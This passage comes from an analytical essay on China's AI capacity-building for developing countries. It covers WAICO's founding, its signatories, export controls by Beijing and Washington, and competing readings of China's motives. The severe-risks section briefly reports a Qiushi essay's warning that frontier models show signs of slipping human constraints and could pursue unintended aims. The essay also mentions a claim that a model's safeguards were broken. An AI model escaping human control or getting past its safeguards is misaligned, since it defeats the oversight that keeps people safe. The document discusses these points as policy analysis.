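China has delivered most widely in weather forecasting. The China Meteorological Administration's warning system, MAZU, uses AI to warn of storms, floods and other hazards. According to Yao, by April 2026 it was running in seven countries, including Pakistan and the Solomon Islands, and more than 40 countries used it through the cloud. Xi's pledge to "enable 30 countries" to use MAZU within five years makes sense only if it refers to full installations, because more than 30 countries were already using the cloud version before the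 speech. Going from seven installations to 30 would be a substantial expansion and would save lives, but it wouldn't necessarily teach anyone to build AI. It therefore counts more as a service than as capacity-building, unless local forecasters learn to adapt the system.

Yao's report has the fullest list of deliveries, but its selection is generous. Along with the Lao centre, its examples of China's "international public goods" include a Chinese firm's driverless trucks at the British port of Felixstowe and an AstraZeneca tool for reporting drug side effects. These are ordinary commercial projects, and Britain does not lack AI capacity. The report also credits China with Sunflower, a model for 31 Ugandan languages that a Ugandan team built on an open-weight model from Alibaba. Sunflower is a good result for Uganda, but Alibaba would presumably have released its model without the action plan.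 Yao concedes that the effectiveness of some projects remains to be tested.

### From an action plan to an organisation

Since 2024 China has added a new document or institution every few months. On 26 July 2025 it issued a broader programme, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), at its annual AI conference in Shanghai. In paragraph 12, on capacity-building, China encourages "leading countries in AI" to cooperate on infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and data sets, and to accept one another's safety tests. The 2024 plan was a list of Chinese offers, whereas this wording extends the responsibility to other countries, including the United States. The 2025 plan is also better on substance because it covers clean power, data centres and computing power, which the 2024 plan left out.

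The *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, followed in September. It calls on all countries to run five "campaigns", for public well-being, science, industry, culture and talent. Most of it concerns how to use AI in hospitals, factories and museums, and capacity-building is largely confined to the talent campaign. It includes no targets or funding.

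On 17 July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and other departments released the next programme, an action plan for AI cooperation and development. According to Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026), its eight headings include data, open-source software, training, safety and "inclusive access to AI computing power". Computing power, the largest component of the divide, now had its own heading, two years after the foreign ministry's plan. The offer is somewhat more credible coming from a planning agency, which has more say over investment than diplomats do, but the published summaries give no figures for the amount of computing power or its price.

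On the same day, the commission released its third annual collection of success stories, ten in all. They show that Chinese projects abroad can work, but not how often, because the sponsor chose its ten best.

Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) describes the eight headings as the "to-do list" of a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). This is an inference, since the commission does not name WAICO in the plan. It is a fair one, because the plan and WAICO appeared in Shanghai within two days of each other.

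Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July. Twelve are in Asia, ten in Africa and four in Latin America and the Caribbean, and the other three are Russia, Belarus and Serbia. Lingua Sinica's list includes Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Pakistan, but no major Western economy. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total to 37, about a quarter of the number that had sponsored the resolution.

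*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists WAICO's aims as international cooperation, global governance and the development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is therefore not a UN agency, although Xi's 2023 initiative had called for talks on an international AI body within the UN framework. Guterres still attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of that initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

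Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China was more cautious in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of outside specialists. Schaefer wrote that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies had not done especially well, and that although this offer was more attractive than most, the test would be whether a broader range of countries signed.

Signing a treaty usually signals only an intention to join, and most treaties take effect only when enough governments have ratified them, though Xi told the conference that WAICO "has come into being". The ministry did not announce how many ratifications WAICO needs, what members will pay or how much China will contribute, and none of these figures appear to have been published since.

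## What China is trying to achieve: the competing readings

Questions about WAICO remain unanswered, so there is much room to argue about what China wants from it and from the capacity-building campaign as a whole. Four motives come up most often: to help poorer countries develop, to win support for Chinese ideas about governing AI, to sell Chinese AI, and to turn other governments against American export controls. A fifth reading, more about effect than motive, is that putting development first pushes the most severe risks aside. Outsiders cannot observe motives, and a government can have several at once, so the practical test is to consider what China would do differently if one of them came first.

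### Help that poorer states asked for

Chinese scholars mostly give the development explanation. In *AI for good, co-creating the future* (2026), Chen described capacity-building as central to China's work on AI governance. Chen is a vice-president of Fudan University and heads the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, so he is not a neutral observer. In a People's Daily article, *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (2026), he presented China as a provider of "international public goods" and WAICO as a supplement to UN bodies. In Global Times' *China’s Capacity Building Action Plan provides strong support to UN’s AI vision* (2024), Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist on the UN AI Advisory Body, compared the action plan to teaching people to fish.

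Demand for AI capacity-building did not originate with China. The organisers of the UN's Global Dialogue collected more than 1,500 written submissions before it met in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

Part of what China supplies can fairly be called a "public good", which economists define as something that nobody can be stopped from using and that one user does not use up. An open-weight model comes close to that, but a place on a training course or an hour on a computing cluster does not. China has been most generous with the things that cost least to share. Participants in a Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised similarly said that Chinese capacity-building had come more through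 model releases than through diplomatic commitments.

If development were China's main aim, I would expect it to spend most on the poorest countries' expensive needs and to check whether the spending worked. Its record of short courses without published evaluations does not fit that well. A defender could reply that China itself is short of advanced chips and that its plans now at least include computing power. I think development is, at most, a real aim with a small budget.

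### Votes and rules

Basu (2026), in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, makes the fullest case that China wants to shape the rules for AI. In this essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Basu argues that China has moved from exporting equipment to reshaping norms, and that it will probably use WAICO to agree positions before taking them to the UN. In Basu's account, the technology expands China's power, and the diplomacy makes its state-centred approach look legitimate. Basu wrongly says that the Group of Friends tabled the 2024 resolution, which the Assembly adopted five months before the group first met.

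Michael Caster of the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 thinks WAICO could matter without replacing any existing institution. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), he argues that training officials and setting technical standards gradually changes what governments regard as normal practice. He adds that China prefers talks among governments to forums such as the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and campaigners also take part.

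The China Media Project finds the same aim in China's official vocabulary. In its Lingua Sinica database, it interprets "multilateralism" and "fairness and inclusiveness" as terms that promote state-centred regulation over individual rights, and "friendship" as implying that partners are expected to accommodate China's core interests. This is useful background but weak evidence of China's aims, because many democracies also praise multilateralism and "Group of Friends" is an ordinary UN label. Finland and Turkey, for example, lead a Group of Friends on mediation.

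A Chinese essay from November 2026 is better evidence. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, published in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, 青原 (2026) wrote that Western countries start from individual rights, while developing countries balance those rights against the public interest and care more about fair development. That is a large claim to make on behalf of more than 100 governments, which had joined a consensus in 2024 on "full respect, promotion and protection of human rights".

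China answers that it imposes nothing. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without having to take sides, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). This does not really meet the objection. If every government may choose its own rules, a citizen whose government uses AI to silence critics has no outside standard to appeal to, which is what Caster fears.

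But there is little sign so far that recipients are adopting China's rules along with its technology. *China’s AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, notes that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines take part in China's Digital Silk Road but draw on their own traditions and on EU and UN norms when they regulate. Basu also doubts that developing countries will align fully with China.

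### From 143 sponsors to 29 signatories

The resolution had 143 sponsors, and WAICO had 29 signatories on its first day, about a fifth as many. Even after eight more signed in late July, roughly three in four developing countries had not. India, Nigeria and Egypt did not sign in either round.

The drop shows that countries could support the resolution without supporting a Chinese-led institution, but not that the absentees have rejected China. A diplomat can sponsor a non-binding text on a short instruction from the capital, while a founding treaty needs legal review, ministers' approval and usually a parliament's. The 143 sponsors also included the United States, which was never likely to join. Some countries moved the other way. Brazil and South Africa were not among the resolution's first 28 sponsors, but both signed the WAICO agreement.

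Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories by the end of June, compared with WAICO's 29, and its declaration is non-binding. Kazakhstan has signed up to both. Participants in the Brookings discussion called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, which seems fair until it publishes a budget. They were wrong to say it had few African participants, since ten of the 29 are African.

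Veronika Blablová, one of the experts CEIAS consulted, suggests a more modest version of the vote-gathering theory, in which WAICO gives China a standing group of supporters for its UN positions and a channel for its AI. Having 37 members would be useful for that purpose, though it is far short of a majority in the 193-member General Assembly.

### Models, cloud services and standards

The commercial reading is that China provides training and infrastructure to create customers. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told CEIAS that China wants open-weight systems to become the global default, undercutting American companies that charge premium prices. Semafor calls the approach "token diplomacy", after the units of text that language models process and companies bill for. DFRLab (2026) describes a shift in the Digital Silk Road since 2023 from cables towards standards,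 training and platforms.

The models have spread. Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded nearly one billion times, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Policy Circle's *China’s AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* reports that downloads of Chinese open-weight models overtook those of American ones in 2025. Both figures are worldwide, and they don't show how many people use the models, because one company's servers may download the same model many times. Data on developing countries are scarcer. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that DeepSeek became the most downloaded mobile app in 140 markets, including Brazil and India, in the weeks after its release.

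The plan's wording gives the commercial reading some support. Its second action, as reproduced in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN*, includes deeper cooperation on the AI "industry and supply chain" alongside health care and poverty reduction. The US State Department goes further, telling Semafor that Chinese partnerships give way to "dependency on Chinese infrastructure". Hudson Institute, an American think tank, warns of a "tech trap" worse than the debt trap it attributes to the Belt and Road.

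Open weights are poorly suited to locking countries in, though, because a ministry can download a Chinese model, retrain it and run it on an American cloud without paying Alibaba. García Herrero sees this as the strategy's main weakness, since a company cannot charge much for something that anyone can copy. Any lasting dependence would have to come from the cloud contracts, chips and maintenance around the model. No published count seems to show whether countries that send officials on Chinese courses later buy more of these products and services, so the commercial reading is plausible but unproven.

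Basu raises a separate worry, that a Chinese model might censor liberal ideas wherever it runs. According to Semafor, the China analyst Samm Sacks replies that some models answer questions abroad that they would refuse in China, and that users can change the restrictions. Countries with engineers are better placed to make those changes.

### Two sets of export controls

Chinese officials are quite open about their disagreement with Washington. Xi told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. In *Qiushi*, 青原 blamed repeated one-sided export controls for widening the gap between North and South. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese institute's account, in which an open approach led by China competes with an American approach based on controls and blocs.

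The *Qiushi* essay supports its case with a World Bank figure that a few developed countries hold 87 per cent of large models. This is hard to reconcile with the UN Scientific Panel's count for 2025, in which Chinese institutions alone produced about a third of the notable models. The essay presents the divide as one between rich countries and everyone else, without mentioning that China is on the better-off side.

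American chip controls are aimed mainly at China, and they don't explain why a country with unreliable electricity has no computing cluster. But two other American measures affected many more countries. The Biden administration's "diffusion" rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers, with India in the second, before the Trump administration repealed it. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred all foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have broken Mythos's safeguards. The order lasted 18 days, according to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026). China's warnings about depending on Washington would have looked well founded to a foreign hospital or ministry that had built a service on one of these models.

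Four months later China proposed controls of its own. The draft of 16 October covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains that the core technology of a large model would need an export licence if it meets any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 computing operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's ten most capable

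The draft would ban outright the export of models trained on China's "core data" and of powerful agents built for uses such as defence.

The exemptions are broad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, and the rules don't cover technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. Kimi K3 exceeds the size limit but is exempt because its developer has released the weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the limit, but it is closed, so the exemption for public technology doesn't apply. The rules would therefore restrict a government that wanted to run a closed Chinese model on its own servers, which a country worried about its data might prefer to do.

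Foreign access to future models is less certain. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), says open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which implies that some would need a licence. Reuters had reported in July that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

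China's commerce ministry defends the draft as routine and aimed at no country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). A state-media commentary in 上游新闻's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) added that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered without difficulty under the interim rules. The draft is much narrower than the American order of June, but China can no longer argue that restricting AI exports for security is wrong in itself. It has to argue about how far the restrictions go, which is a much less stirring message for the Global South.

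### Washington's counter-offer

The Trump administration has rejected the UN as a place to govern AI while accepting much of China's diagnosis. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", Axios (2025) reported. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration had complained of growing Chinese influence in international bodies, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. An executive order the same month aimed to spread American technology, standards and governance models through exports.

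In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in New Delhi, Kratsios (2026) said developing countries were falling behind and lacked both money and technical skill. He announced AI programmes at several American development and export lenders, a new World Bank fund, and a Tech Prosperity Corps of volunteers to help countries that import American systems. This is capacity-building under another name, openly tied to selling those systems. Critics who think China's programme seeks markets and a role in setting rules should think the same of this one.

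The June order damaged the American offer. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the order showed the strategy behind the export programme was "no longer relevant" to decision-makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Participants in the Brookings discussion said many Pax Silica members have since sought reassurance that they will keep their access to American models.

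### Severe risks

One safety concern is that a campaign about access leaves little room to address dangers such as a model escaping human control. The concern has some basis, since governments ranked capacity above safety in what they asked for. It also applies to Washington, since Kratsios said in New Delhi that a focus on "speculative risks" isolates developing countries.

China's texts do address safety. The 2024 plan has a safety goal, and Wang Yi said when launching it that AI must stay under human control. The *Qiushi* essay warns in far starker terms that frontier models already show signs of slipping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion" could leave AI pursuing aims that people never intended, even to the point of endangering humanity's existence. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Carnegie's Matt Sheehan said no Chinese outlet of such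 authority had used stronger language about existential risk. The same post cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

*携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a companion piece from the journal's website, 求是网, proposes remedies that are milder than the warning. They include red lines and emergency systems, along with computing power and training for the Global South, but cooperation would start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Starting there is sensible diplomacy, but it also puts off the hardest problem.

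Chatham House points out that "human control" in China also means, in practice, control by party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration, which censors the internet. A rule that keeps a model under its operators' control may therefore both reduce the risk of an AI takeover and strengthen censorship.

China seems to be handling the gravest risks mainly with the United States. The two governments have agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear-weapons decisions, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI. So the capacity campaign has not stopped China from discussing severe risks elsewhere, though it is unclear whether WAICO's members will take part in those discussions.

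### What developing countries want from both

Officials from developing countries tend to talk more about having a choice than about taking sides. Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads Tanzania's ICT Commission, told Semafor that America "leads the pack" and that China is catching up. Chinese companies built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans, yet Mwasaga is developing a national system on which start-ups can use either Chinese or American models. Tanzania signed the WAICO agreement about two weeks after the Geneva meetings where Semafor spoke to him. Cameroon, one of the 29 original signatories, is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe.

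Southeast Asian governments also keep their options open. Xinhua quoted Indonesia's economics minister, Airlangga Hartarto, as calling AI "the next chapter" in cooperation with China. An unnamed Asian diplomat was less enthusiastic, telling Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries", according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

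Brazil joined WAICO, while its own AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Costa Rica joined Pax Silica and used the UN dialogue to propose common terms, risk categories and incident reports by 2027, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). An African initiative aims to build models in African languages and charge for computing in local currencies. These schemes would reduce dependence on both China and the United States, which neither country's programme is designed to do.

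Bargaining works only while there are two suppliers. A country that can credibly turn to an American model will get better terms from a Chinese company, and vice versa. Most developing countries therefore have a reason to accept Chinese help without wanting China to win, and this may explain their signatures better than agreement with China's view of human rights does.

### What would tell the readings apart

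Most of the readings are compatible. A Chinese-trained engineer in Vientiane benefits Laos, is likely to buy Chinese software, and may support China's positions in standards meetings. Observers can tell the motives apart only when China has to give something up for one of them.

| Reading | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Published spending that favours the poorest countries, with outside evaluation | Computing offers that stay without amounts or prices |
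| Rule-making | WAICO members voting together against human rights language | Members splitting at the UN as they do now on other subjects |
| Markets | Cloud and equipment contracts that regularly follow training | Courses that also teach American and local systems |
| Rivalry | A campaign that fades if Washington relaxes its controls | Steady funding after a US-Chinese settlement |
| Safety pushed aside | A WAICO work programme without model testing or incident reporting | Shared tests for loss of control that can delay a release |

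China's final export list should be the first of these tests. If Beijing lets companies keep releasing the weights of their best models, it will give up some control and probably some profit, and the development reading will look stronger. If it keeps the best models at home and offers the Global South older ones, it will be doing roughly what it accuses Washington of doing.
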